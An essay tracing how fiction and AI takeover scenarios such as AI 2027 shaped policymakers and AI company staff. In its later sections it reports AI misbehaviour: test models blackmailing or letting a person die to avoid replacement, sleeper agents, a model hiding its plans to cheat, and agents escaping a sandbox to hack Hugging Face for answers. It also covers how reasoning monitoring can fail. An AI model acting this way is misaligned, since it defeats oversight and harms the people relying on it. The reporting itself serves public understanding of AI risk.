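Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997) is about a scientist who attacks New York with an engineered virus. President Bill Clinton read it early in 1998 and asked officials whether such an attack was plausible, according to aides interviewed by the *New York Times* that year. On 10 April he discussed biological weapons with a group of outside scientists at the White House. In a speech on 22 May he announced that the government would stockpile medicines and vaccines, and in June he asked Congress for an extra $294 million to defend against biological and chemical attacks.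 The speech and budget request are public documents, but the evidence linking them to the novel comes from the aides' accounts.

The aides' story is plausible, but Clinton's government had been working on the problem since a Japanese cult released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Clinton signed a counterterrorism directive that June, and in 1996 Congress funded training for city emergency services to deal with such attacks. As with *WarGames*, the president put his question to people who already thought the danger was real and knew what they wanted to buy.

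The case closest to AI takeover is *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI called the Entity tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel. President Joe Biden watched it at Camp David in 2023. When Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October that year, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him "plenty more to worry about".

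Reed was in a good position to know, and he spoke within months of the screening. But he was also publicising the order, and he named other things that had impressed Biden, including fake images of the president and software that can clone a voice from a few seconds of recording. Given the dates, the film can't explain much either. It opened on 12 July, and on 21 July the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies and said that it was already developing an executive order.

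The order required developers to tell the government about their most powerful models and share the results of safety tests. Anyone worried about the Entity would have wanted this requirement, but so would the experts Biden had been consulting since the spring. The film may have kept his attention on the subject while his staff finished the order. President Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

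### Invasion stories and imaginary spies

Fiction can also lead officials to act on a danger that is mostly imaginary. In 1906 the *Daily Mail* serialised William Le Queux's novel *The Invasion of 1910*, in which a German army lands in England with the help of spies. His *Spies of the Kaiser* followed in 1909. Readers sent Le Queux reports of suspicious foreigners, which he passed to his friend James Edmonds, the army officer who ran the War Office's tiny counter-espionage section.

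Edmonds put such reports before a government committee in spring 1909. He had 5 cases for 1907 and 47 for 1908, an increase more likely due to more people looking for spies than to more German spying. The committee concluded that Germany had an extensive espionage system in Britain and recommended a Secret Service Bureau, which opened that October and later became MI5 and MI6. The committee's papers survive, so each of these steps is unusually well documented for a case this old.

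Christopher Andrew, MI5's official historian, found that the network of invasion spies did not exist. Germany did have some agents in Britain, but they worked for its navy and mainly sought naval secrets. The new bureau proved useful against them, though historians dispute how many it caught when war came in 1914. The invasion stories and a panic about German battleships both contributed to the bureau's creation. But the stories also made the evidence less reliable, because readers reported what the stories had led them to expect and officials counted those reports as independent confirmation.

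The Strategic Defense Initiative is a more disputed case. Bankston says that the science fiction writers Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle directly inspired it, and New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* treats *WarGames* as one of several cases from those years. In a recollection recorded by Web of Stories, a sceptic remembers telling the group that the shield obviously wouldn't work, and being told that it didn't have to, because it would get them a new space programme. If that is right, the writers influenced policy as lobbyists, and their novels may have done little except give them access to officials.

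### A House of Dynamite and the Pentagon's reply

Officials sometimes respond to a film by disputing it. In Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025), the American government has only a few minutes to respond to a single nuclear missile heading for Chicago. The military's interceptors fail. When a character puts the interceptors' chance of success at 61%, the defence secretary complains that $50 billion has bought a coin toss.

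In October 2025, Bloomberg obtained an internal memo in which the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency prepared its staff to correct the film's "false assumptions". The agency accepted that a miss made for good drama, but said that its interceptors had hit every target in tests for more than a decade. Independent experts replied that the agency had run only a handful of those tests and had planned them in advance. Over the programme's history, the interceptors had hit 12 targets in 21 attempts, or 57%, slightly below the rate in the film.

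The memo is good evidence that the film worried the agency, and the public learned things about missile defence from the argument about it that most people had not known. But there is no public sign that the film changed the programme. The agency responsible for the interceptors would have had to admit the problem itself. Latham, by contrast, could tell Reagan that the problem was worse than he thought without embarrassing the NSA, which stood to gain authority from the answer.

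### When fiction led to action

Four conditions seem to have helped a story lead to action: a leader or committee willing to listen, a specific question staff could answer, an office with the power to act, and a remedy already prepared.

| Story | Who listened | Question for staff | Office able to act | Remedy to hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* | Reagan | Could someone break into military computers? | NSA | A 1977 directive to extend |
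| *The Day After* | Reagan | None in particular | Many | A freeze, which he opposed |
| *The Cobra Event* | Clinton | Is such an attack plausible? | Health and defence departments | Stockpiles and training |
| *Dead Reckoning* | Biden | None on record | White House staff | An order already in preparation |
| Le Queux's stories | A government committee | Are there German spies in Britain? | War Office and Admiralty | A secret service bureau |
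| *A House of Dynamite* | No leader on record | Do the interceptors work? | Missile Defense Agency | None agreed |

*The Day After* is the most instructive of these cases because it moved Reagan emotionally but did not change his policy. He had no narrow question to send to Vessey, and he had already rejected the remedy that the film's supporters wanted. An official's willingness to listen is evidently not enough. Having a remedy ready may matter most, since in the cases where policy did change, officials mainly extended or funded something that specialists had already been asking for.

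It is hard to credit a film with a change in policy, because a film is most likely to lead to action when an office already has a plan and a reason to push it. That office might well have succeeded without the film.

AI takeover stories meet some of these conditions better than others. A president who read AI 2027 and asked whether it could happen would not get a clear answer in a week, because experts have argued about it for months without agreeing. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also said their scenario contained no recommendation. A question such as "Could someone steal the weights of our best model?" is much closer to the one Vessey was given, and a security agency could probably answer it.

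A serious weakness of the comparison is that it uses the cases people remember. The Reagan Library lists more than 300 screenings during Reagan's presidency. He saw *Octopussy*, in which a Soviet general plots to explode a nuclear bomb on an American air base, two weeks before *WarGames*. He saw *Red Dawn*, about a Soviet invasion of the United States, ten days before he signed NSDD-145. In June 1986 he saw *Short Circuit*, a comedy about a military robot that comes to life and escapes. Nobody credits any of these three films with leading to a directive. Weinberg, who watched hundreds of films with Reagan, wrote that *WarGames* was the only one he knew to have affected Reagan's thinking.

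Most of the films were comedies, romances and old favourites with no bearing on policy, so the true success rate is higher than one in 300. The list is also incomplete, because it omits *The Day After*. A full count of failures would need to include every frightening film and novel that a leader watched or read and then forgot, and few people record those.

One well-documented failure is *Amerika*, a long series about life in a United States under Soviet control that ABC broadcast in 1987. William Adams, one of the researchers who had studied *The Day After*, expected the series to matter, so he polled viewers before and after it, and the think tank EPPC (1987) published the results. Before the series, 45% said the country spent too much on its military, and afterwards 42% of those who had watched it said so. The share who thought it spent too little was 15% both times.

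## US political leaders who read or cited the scenarios

JD Vance is the most senior politician to have said in public that he read one of the three works. He said so in an interview published on 21 May 2025, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, which was mostly about immigration and covered AI only briefly. Vance gave the interview at the US embassy in Rome, on a day when he had also talked with Pope Leo XIV.

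### What Vance said in May 2025

Vance began by playing down AI's effect on jobs. He said that people in the 1970s predicted cash machines would put hundreds of thousands of bank tellers out of work, but that there are more tellers now than there were then. He expected AI to give truck drivers more sleep and better wages, and he called the pace of change "relatively slow". He worried more about relationships. Young people were already dating less, he said, and he feared that teenagers who got used to chatbots would find other people less satisfying.

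Vance then turned to security, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *AI #117*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter. Vance said we could soon wake up in a world with no cybersecurity, where no bank account is safe and AI has disabled our communications or turned them against us. He said this worried him, then added, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," though he hadn't listened to the podcast. Douthat replied that the paper would have given him the gist, and neither of them discussed it further.

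Vance didn't name AI 2027, though Douthat had released his interview with Kokotajlo only six days earlier. He also mentioned nothing he could only have learned from the text, such as OpenBrain, the two endings or an AI that lies to the people training it. AI 2027 does include AI that can hack on its own, but American officials have worried about hacking for decades, as the history of *WarGames* shows. Vance's description of the pace of change as slow also conflicts with the story's account of 2027. He seems to have read at least some of AI 2027 without adopting its dates.

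Vance hadn't mentioned AI escaping human control, so Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control in some way, short of "the ultimate Skynet scenario". Vance said he didn't know, and that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Readers of the interview disagree about whether this answer was a success or a failure for AI 2027. Mowshowitz thought the answer was much better than he would have expected, because Vance took the question seriously.

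Vance then said that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI but that the Church was, and he hoped Pope Leo would provide it. This is a surprising conclusion for a reader of AI 2027, because in both of its endings an AI company and its partners in the US government, of which Vance is a leading member, make the decisions that matter.

### Vance's later remarks

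Douthat interviewed Vance again in June 2026, in *JD Vance on the Morality of the Trump Administration*. They discussed a peace deal with Iran, Vance's new book about returning to Christianity, and his differences with the Pope over the war. AI did not come up, even when they talked about the Pope. This is weak evidence about Vance's views because Douthat chose most of the questions, though Vance could easily have mentioned AI takeover if it had become one of his priorities.

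Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* reports an interview from later in 2026 in which a Christian podcaster asked Vance about the end times. Vance said a burial ceremony for a retired AI model made him very uncomfortable, and that asking AI for marital advice was "kind of satanic". Earlier that year, he had told Air Force Academy graduates that humans, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions. He also continued to argue for AI innovation without "excessive regulation".

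Most of this develops the worry about chatbots and relationships that Vance described in 2025 before he mentioned the paper. His speech to the Air Force graduates comes closer to loss of control, but it is about weapons, and the Pentagon has had a directive on autonomous weapons since 2012. None of Vance's public acts seems to follow from AI 2027. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which came out two months after the first interview, includes research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work, but nothing public seems to connect those parts of the plan with Vance's reading.

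Others close to the president had also come across the scenarios, including Ivanka Trump, who had posted about *Situational Awareness* but held no office. Vance's remark is unusual among office-holders. Hearing records are the best place to check whether members of Congress were reading the same works.

### The hearing of 25 June 2025

Five weeks after Vance's interview, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party questioned three witnesses about AI. Nobody in the published transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), mentions AI 2027, *Situational Awareness* or their authors. The transcript leaves out the witnesses' written statements and the answers they sent in afterwards, so a reference could still appear there.

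Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played members a film clip, which he said came from *The Matrix* and showed "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He called this a nightmare scenario that should wake Congress up. He then announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people.

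The clip can't have done much to produce the bill, since he was already working on it. He used a familiar story to explain a remedy he already had, much as officials did in the 1980s. His nightmare was also partly about China, which he said would use AGI to watch and suppress Americans. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Mowshowitz complained that the clip wasn't really from *The Matrix*. He also pointed out the more serious problem that nobody knows how to make AGI do either thing the bill would require.

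Four of the 14 members who questioned the witnesses raised loss of control directly. Krishnamoorthi and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about experiments at Anthropic, whose co-founder Jack Clark was a witness. Clark described one in which Anthropic asked its model Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company. Claude could read emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some versions of the test, Claude threatened to reveal the affair.

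Dunn asked whether he should be worried that his computer could turn on him. Clark said he should not be, because American companies do this research and publish it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave normally for six months and then change. Clark said that research had shown such "sleeper agents" to be possible, and that a team at Anthropic would need about a month to check one model for this behavior. Dunn said he was not sure he felt "a lot better". Krishnamoorthi asked about another test, in which an AI called Alex could avoid being replaced by letting a man called Kyle die. Clark confirmed that Alex had let Kyle die in the test, in extreme circumstances.

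These tests are short stories with a setting, characters and a motive, but unlike in AI 2027, a real model chose what happened next. That made them much more useful to a politician than a forecast. Dunn didn't have to defend anybody's guess about 2027. Clark's own company had published the result, so he couldn't dismiss it as fiction. Any detailed stories about AI that reached this committee were mostly tests of this kind.

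Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI, and whether any country's mistake, including America's, could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. She ran out of time and asked for written answers. She attributed her concern to the testimony of another witness, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official from the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Beall had cited Nobel laureates and winners of the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science.

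Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, made the remarks that most resembled the plot of AI 2027. He said he understood that AI systems would soon do their own research and write their own rules, sometimes in ways that people couldn't control, and he asked where the red line was. Beall answered that the danger starts when an AI can build its own successors, and Moran agreed. Clark added that nobody would want the next system to be designed by one that occasionally tries blackmail.

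Moran didn't say where he had learned this. It could have come from AI 2027, a briefing, an aide or Clark's newsletter. Clark, whose company was trying to build "powerful AI", told the committee that it could be built by late 2026 or early 2027, and compared it to a country of geniuses in a data centre. Members who left the hearing expecting something dramatic in 2027 had therefore heard that date from a source other than AI 2027.

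Beall also recalled that Xi Jinping had displayed *The Master Algorithm*, a popular book about machine learning, on a shelf during his 2018 New Year's address. Beall called this a very clear sign that Chinese leaders took AI seriously. They may well have, but a book on a shelf is even weaker evidence of influence than Vance's remark, because Vance at least said he had read the paper.

The AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called this the most "AGI-serious" congressional discussion in history, though most of it was still about chips, electricity, jobs and beating China. Ritchie Torres of New York, for example, brought up superintelligence only to say that the first country to reach it would probably be the superpower of the century.

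### September 2025 and April 2026

On 17 September 2025, a House subcommittee held a hearing on the future of AI. According to the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), nobody there mentioned *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* or AI 2027. The book's absence doesn't mean much, because it had gone on sale only the day before, but AI 2027 had been out for more than five months.

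Members and witnesses did cite other people's predictions. Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the hearing, cited Elon Musk's prediction that the "singularity" could arrive as early as 2026. The economist Samuel Hammond, a witness, called that aggressive but expected something like it this decade. He repeated Clark's forecast from June, making this the second committee to hear it. He also said that he first became interested in the subject as a boy, when he read a 1999 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that predicted human-level AI by 2029. The book's forecast thus helped shape what Congress heard 26 years later.

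Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, read aloud a passage by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good argued in 1965 that the first machine better than people at every intellectual task would set off an "intelligence explosion" and be the last invention people need ever make. Burlison stopped before the end of Good's sentence, which adds the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

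Burlison's quotation shows why it is hard to attribute a politician's talk of self-improving AI to a modern scenario. The idea was 60 years old, and a congressman could find it without having heard of Kokotajlo or Aschenbrenner. The idea also doesn't have to frighten anyone. Burlison, for example, went on to compare AI to the tractor, which made each farmer more productive.

When Mace asked what would worry Hammond most once AI could build better AI, he answered that people might lose control of the systems themselves or of who has them. Mace took this to mean hacking, and they went on to discuss that. Another witness, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, was far more sceptical of AGI and existential threats and wanted Congress to concentrate on fraud, bias and jobs. Much of the remaining discussion was about jobs.

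By April 2026, members of another House Oversight subcommittee were more worried. Newsday described a roundtable at which each lawmaker raised worries about AI, from explicit fake images to its use in the war with Iran. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". At the hearing in September, he had asked about trade schools, bots and Taiwanese chips. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, had no faith that Congress would set sensible rules before "the house is on fire". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told the lawmakers he didn't think AI would kill us but that the government should pay for serious safety research.

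Newsday's account of the roundtable mentions no scenario, but no transcript seems to be public, so a passing reference may have gone unreported. Newsday reports that many members were worried about Mythos, a model Anthropic had recently announced and was offering only to selected customers because it appeared able to hack banks, companies and government agencies. The only fiction mentioned in the account is *Star Trek*, which Burlison brought up to express his admiration for a company's automated factories.

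### Sanders and the proposed ban

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont went further than the other leaders. On 3 September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Such a ban is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares want.

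In a 2025 Gizmodo interview, *Bernie Sanders Reveals the AI ‘Doomsday Scenario’ That Worries Top Experts*, Sanders talked mostly about jobs and inequality. The headline's "doomsday scenario" was a general fear of losing control of AI, not a particular published story. He mentioned talking with experts and chief executives but didn't name them. In February 2026 he met industry leaders in California and then told a Stanford audience that Congress and the public were very unprepared for what was coming, according to his Senate office's *‘Slow this thing down’*. Ro Khanna, the local congressman, said they had met senior leaders at the most prominent companies, but both men declined to identify them.

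Around the same time, Sanders appeared in a viral video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Ladish as part of an effort by some people in AI safety to convince the public that superintelligence could end civilisation. The effort includes sponsored social media posts and work with YouTube stars, and Ladish features prominently in the trailer for *The AI Doc*. Sanders therefore had direct contact with someone who shares the scenario writers' concerns. That conversation could have influenced him more than any text, but it doesn't show that he had read a scenario.

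On 29 April, Sanders brought American and Chinese scientists together at the Capitol. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*, he cited a 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and the heads of three leading AI companies, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He also cited the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. The physicist Max Tegmark, one of the panellists, thought the risk of civilisation collapsing was probably much higher.

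Twelve days later, in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, the senator called for progress towards a treaty to ban superintelligence. The incident he later cited most often came afterwards, in July, when more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the restricted environment for a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. The incident can't have given him the idea of a ban, but it probably made a bill easier to propose.

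After July, Sanders based his case mainly on recent events. On 10 August he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about stories that they were losing control of their technology (Sanders, 2026). His Senate office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes messages that the escaped agents had sent each other, including "We should obey collective", and notes that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. It also quotes promises by Meta and OpenAI to stop development if they couldn't make it safe, and by Anthropic to pause. The announcement doesn't name any scenario or book.

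The bill's permanent ban also covers systems able to overthrow governments or resist being shut down. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules. Companies that broke the law could be dissolved, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The United States would also seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere. Yudkowsky and Soares's book shares that global aim, but the bill would let work on less powerful systems resume under supervision.

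Sanders could have found the idea of a ban in several other places. In Pekingnology's transcript of the April event, the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi refers to a statement on superintelligence that he, Tegmark and another panellist, Xue Lan, had supported. Sanders also had his own reasons to want tight control of AI companies. He has spent his career attacking the power of very rich people, and a warning about AI takeover gave him a new argument against them. He presented the bill as a way to stop "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" from deciding humanity's future.

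Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* contrasts this with the Senate's AI forums in 2023, where technology executives had told senators what rules they could accept. The list of speakers for the briefing included nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

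Two of the three speakers had written about AI takeover. Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with a story in which a small team uses a secret AI to take over the world, and in 2022 Cotra published a long essay on how ordinary training methods could lead to an AI takeover. Senators could have heard the main ideas of a scenario from people who had worked one out in detail. Because the briefing was private, there is no public record of which senators came or what they heard.

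### Kokotajlo at the Senate

Two weeks later, on 30 September 2026, AI 2027's lead author, Kokotajlo, testified in person before the Senate's subcommittee on disaster management, chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. His five-minute opening statement, published in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), didn't mention AI 2027. He introduced himself as a former OpenAI forecaster who had resigned partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly, and partly to speak more freely.

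Many of the ideas from the middle of AI 2027 were still there, without the fictional company OpenBrain or the month-by-month dates. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to automate AI research and put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at about 50%. People who now manage AI workers would become more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would depend on the AIs' own explanations to know what was going on. Misaligned systems might then hide evidence of their misbehaviour.

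He used the Hugging Face incident instead of the story. He said that about 1,000 agents had taken part, and that a company that automated its research would have swarms hundreds of times larger. The agents had passed safety tests with reasonable scores, he said, but carried out the attack even though they knew it was outside their assigned task. He warned that such problems would become harder to notice because AI systems increasingly recognise when they are being tested, reveal less of their reasoning and are becoming better hackers than any human. He also quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who admitted that he barely looks at raw code any more.

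Kokotajlo recommended much greater transparency. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had been able to examine only one of several incidents and had only six days on OpenAI's premises to do it. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. He also recommended moving computing power away from AI research. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic each used around half of theirs for it, and that cutting this to, for example, 10% would slow the race and leave more for customers and safety work.

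Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the best-known detailed scenario, AI 2027, chose instead to persuade senators with a general argument, a real event and specific requests. Five minutes is too short for a long story, and a senator could easily have dismissed one as science fiction. Leaving the scenario out also avoided a discussion of why it was called AI 2027. But the scenario may still have mattered, since it had made him well known, and a less famous former OpenAI employee might not have been invited.

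Kokotajlo's appearance at the hearing doesn't show that Hawley had read AI 2027 or agreed with its author. A viewer who watched the full two-hour hearing said in a comment under Kokotajlo's post that Hawley stressed clear legal liability for companies whose AI causes harm, while Kokotajlo thought liability was necessary but not enough. Another commenter was surprised by how many politicians were now "saying the thing". The comment fairly describes the change since June 2025, when Krishnamoorthi relied on a film to show what loss of control might look like.

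### Officials who disagreed

Members of the Trump administration rejected parts of the argument. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, wrote on X in August 2025 that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. He said they had predicted that one leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind, but that the best models had instead stayed close together and kept overtaking one another.

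This objection is stronger against scenarios in which one company suddenly leaps ahead than against AI 2027, where close competition with China drives the "race" ending. Rivals could also all automate their research at about the same time. Sacks's point still counts against any forecast that a single AI will quickly get too far ahead for others to check it.

His colleague Sriram Krishnan was angry at having been misled about the date, according to Marcus, a critic of the scenario. If so, Krishnan or his colleagues had probably taken the forecast seriously, since people don't usually feel misled by forecasts they dismissed.

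Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to Sanders's panel with Chinese scientists by writing that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard, according to Pekingnology. Bessent did not deny that AI could escape human control, but he gave priority to a different danger, as Vance had done when Douthat asked him about a pause.

### Who read what

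| Person | Work | Evidence of reading | Stated effect | Later action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JD Vance | AI 2027, almost certainly | His own word, with no details from the text | None, though he said he was worried just before he mentioned it | Argued against "excessive regulation" and for human control of life-and-death decisions |
| Sriram Krishnan | AI 2027 | Second-hand, from Marcus | Anger at having been misled | None known |
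| Raja Krishnamoorthi | *The Matrix* | Played a clip to the committee | Called it a wake-up call for Congress | Announced the AGI Safety Act, which he was already working on |
| Eric Burlison | I. J. Good's 1965 essay | Read out a passage, without its final condition | None | Asked in April 2026 how districts could attract AI companies |
| Bernie Sanders | None named in the announcement of his bill | None in the announcement | Credited scientists, company promises and recent incidents | Proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a Senate briefing |
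| Josh Hawley | None known | None known, though AI 2027's lead author testified to his subcommittee | None known | Chaired the hearing and stressed legal liability |

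## Discussion and decisions inside AI companies

Daniel Kokotajlo is the clearest case of someone whose career was changed by a scenario he wrote. In 2021 he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a forecast of the next five years of AI. OpenAI hired him for its policy team a year later, and Scott Alexander implies on Astral Codex Ten that the forecast was the reason. Alexander says Kokotajlo got nearly everything right, with some exceptions. Kokotajlo expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda that didn't happen.

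OpenAI can't have hired him for that record, though, because in 2022 most of the forecast had yet to come true or fail. It may have liked the way he reasoned. He had also worked on AI forecasting at research organisations, and that experience might have got him the job even without the forecast.

Joining OpenAI also delayed Kokotajlo's next scenario, because the company limited how far he could speculate in public. The sequel he had promised, about 2027 and beyond, did not appear until after he left in 2024. But forecasting was part of his job there, as he told the Senate, so some colleagues may have heard parts of AI 2027 years before anyone else did.

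### AI 2027 among company researchers

Some company researchers read AI 2027 before it was published. Neel Nanda, who led a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models, reviewed the text and later wrote that it had made his thinking more concrete. Expert feedback and experience at OpenAI also informed the scenario, according to its introduction. Staff who found the story realistic may partly have been recognising their own ideas.

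Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a talk at OpenAI within weeks of publication, although Kokotajlo had left the company only a year earlier in a dispute that the *New York Times* covered.

The most informative public response from a named employee came from Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI. In an online exchange with Kokotajlo, he agreed that it would be risky if one company had no competitors and used its best AI only internally. But he thought the scenario's timelines were "too aggressive", and expected progress to continue along METR's trend in the length of tasks that models can complete rather than explode.

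Barak also expected several companies to train and release models in quick succession. In place of Agent-4, the misaligned model in the story, he imagined "Agent-X-n", where X stands for any of several companies and n for a large number of versions. He thought each version would be only a little more capable than the one before and, if companies did their job right, also better aligned.

Kokotajlo conceded the timelines had been a bit too fast. His median was by then 2029, and the rest of his team's was 2032, but he doubted a few more years would make the world very different. He cared more about Barak's last point. Companies have no perfect test for alignment, so each new version might only appear better aligned while the faults that the tests miss get worse. Small steps help if people can see what went wrong at the last one, but otherwise a long series of them could end in the same place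 as one big step.

Later events gave some support to both Barak and Kokotajlo. OpenAI and Anthropic have advanced close together, much as Barak expected. But the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had reasonable scores on alignment tests, the kind of failure Kokotajlo had described. Nothing in the exchange suggests that AI 2027 changed Barak's mind about the danger, but it gave him a model he could refer to by name when arguing, as it had for Wei Dai.

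Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, works at a venture firm that invested early in Anthropic, according to Astral Codex Ten. Anthropic has written its own scenarios about competition with China. In June 2026, two of its staff, Marina Favaro and the co-founder Jack Clark, warned that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement. They based this warning on company records rather than a scenario. They said that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

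In AI 2027, OpenBrain automates its programming first and its research afterwards. Clark and Favaro's essay describes roughly the first half of that process, which they could notice without a fictional scenario because they could count the code. Reading AI 2027 might have helped someone see sooner where the numbers could lead, but so might knowing I. J. Good's 1965 essay.

### Whether models should reason in words

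Alexander hoped for one specific effect on company researchers. AI models now solve hard problems by writing out their reasoning, reading it back and continuing from there. People can read this reasoning too, so they have a chance to notice when a model plans something it shouldn't. In AI 2027, OpenBrain partly gives this up by letting its model pass long lists of numbers, which people can't read, from one step of its reasoning to the next.

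A model that reasons in lists of numbers can pass on far more information than one that reasons in words. A model that chooses each fragment of text from 100,000 possibilities passes on about 17 bits per fragment (log₂ 100,000). A list of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 64,000 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much, though not all of that would be useful. In the milder ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain regains control partly by building models that reason in English again.

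On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested that a researcher deciding whether to give up readable reasoning in a model might remember it as the choice from AI 2027. This is easier to test than most hopes for the scenario, because he named both the kind of reader and the decision. The best confirmation would be a company document or a researcher's own account that gives the scenario as a reason. A company keeping its models' reasoning readable would not be enough, because companies had other reasons to do that before AI 2027 came out.

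When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said that readable reasoning could let staff monitor a model, provided that they did not train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. In March 2025, a few weeks before AI 2027 appeared, OpenAI researchers showed why that condition matters by penalising a model whenever it wrote down a plan to cheat on coding tasks. The model continued to cheat but stopped writing down its plans.

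In July 2025, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published a paper urging developers to consider how their choices affect people's ability to monitor a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo and Nanda were among them. If the paper has led a company to keep reasoning readable, Kokotajlo influenced that decision, but through a technical argument that his co-authors would probably have made without him.

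By September 2026, Kokotajlo was telling senators that the "golden era" of reading models' thoughts seemed to be ending, as he had predicted. Models can become harder to follow without anyone choosing unreadable reasoning, for instance if they learn to do more of their reasoning before they write anything down, so this doesn't show that researchers ignored the story's lesson.

### The warnings of 2026

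Resignations over safety were already familiar by 2026. In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning of several interconnected crises. Business Today (2026) reported that the letter referred heavily to poets such as Rainer Maria Rilke, and that Sharma feared humanity's technical power was outgrowing its wisdom. That moral conviction doesn't depend on any particular AI scenario.

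The largest collective warning came on 28 July, after OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment. In an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", staff at several leading companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The letter had more than 1,100 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) gives a count of more than 1,300, presumably because people kept signing.

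The timing suggests that the escape prompted many of the more than one thousand signatories to sign, though they can't all have had the same reason. The letter is about the automation of AI research, which is also the central danger in AI 2027. However, the signatories' employers were openly trying to automate this research, so staff who signed could have worried about it without reading any scenario.

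The most detailed account of how someone came to act concerns Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Coxon, who was 27, had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so resigning cost him much more than signing a letter would have, though he kept his equity in OpenAI.

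Most of what is known about Jacob Coxon's earlier views comes from a *Wall Street Journal* profile, summarised in *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026). At school he came across *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book of mostly abstract argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. GPT-3 amazed him in 2020, and after university he joined London's rationalist community, which had discussed AI risk for years. He noticed when members of OpenAI's safety team began to leave but was not alarmed, because he assumed governments would coordinate to slow AI down if they had to.

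METR reported in late August that the Hugging Face attack was worse than people had first understood, and Coxon called this "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment". He considered moving to safety work but decided that even this would make him complicit in the race. He told Axios that models can now detect when they are being tested, which used to be science fiction and had become "just a daily fact" of working with them. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he expected a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners.

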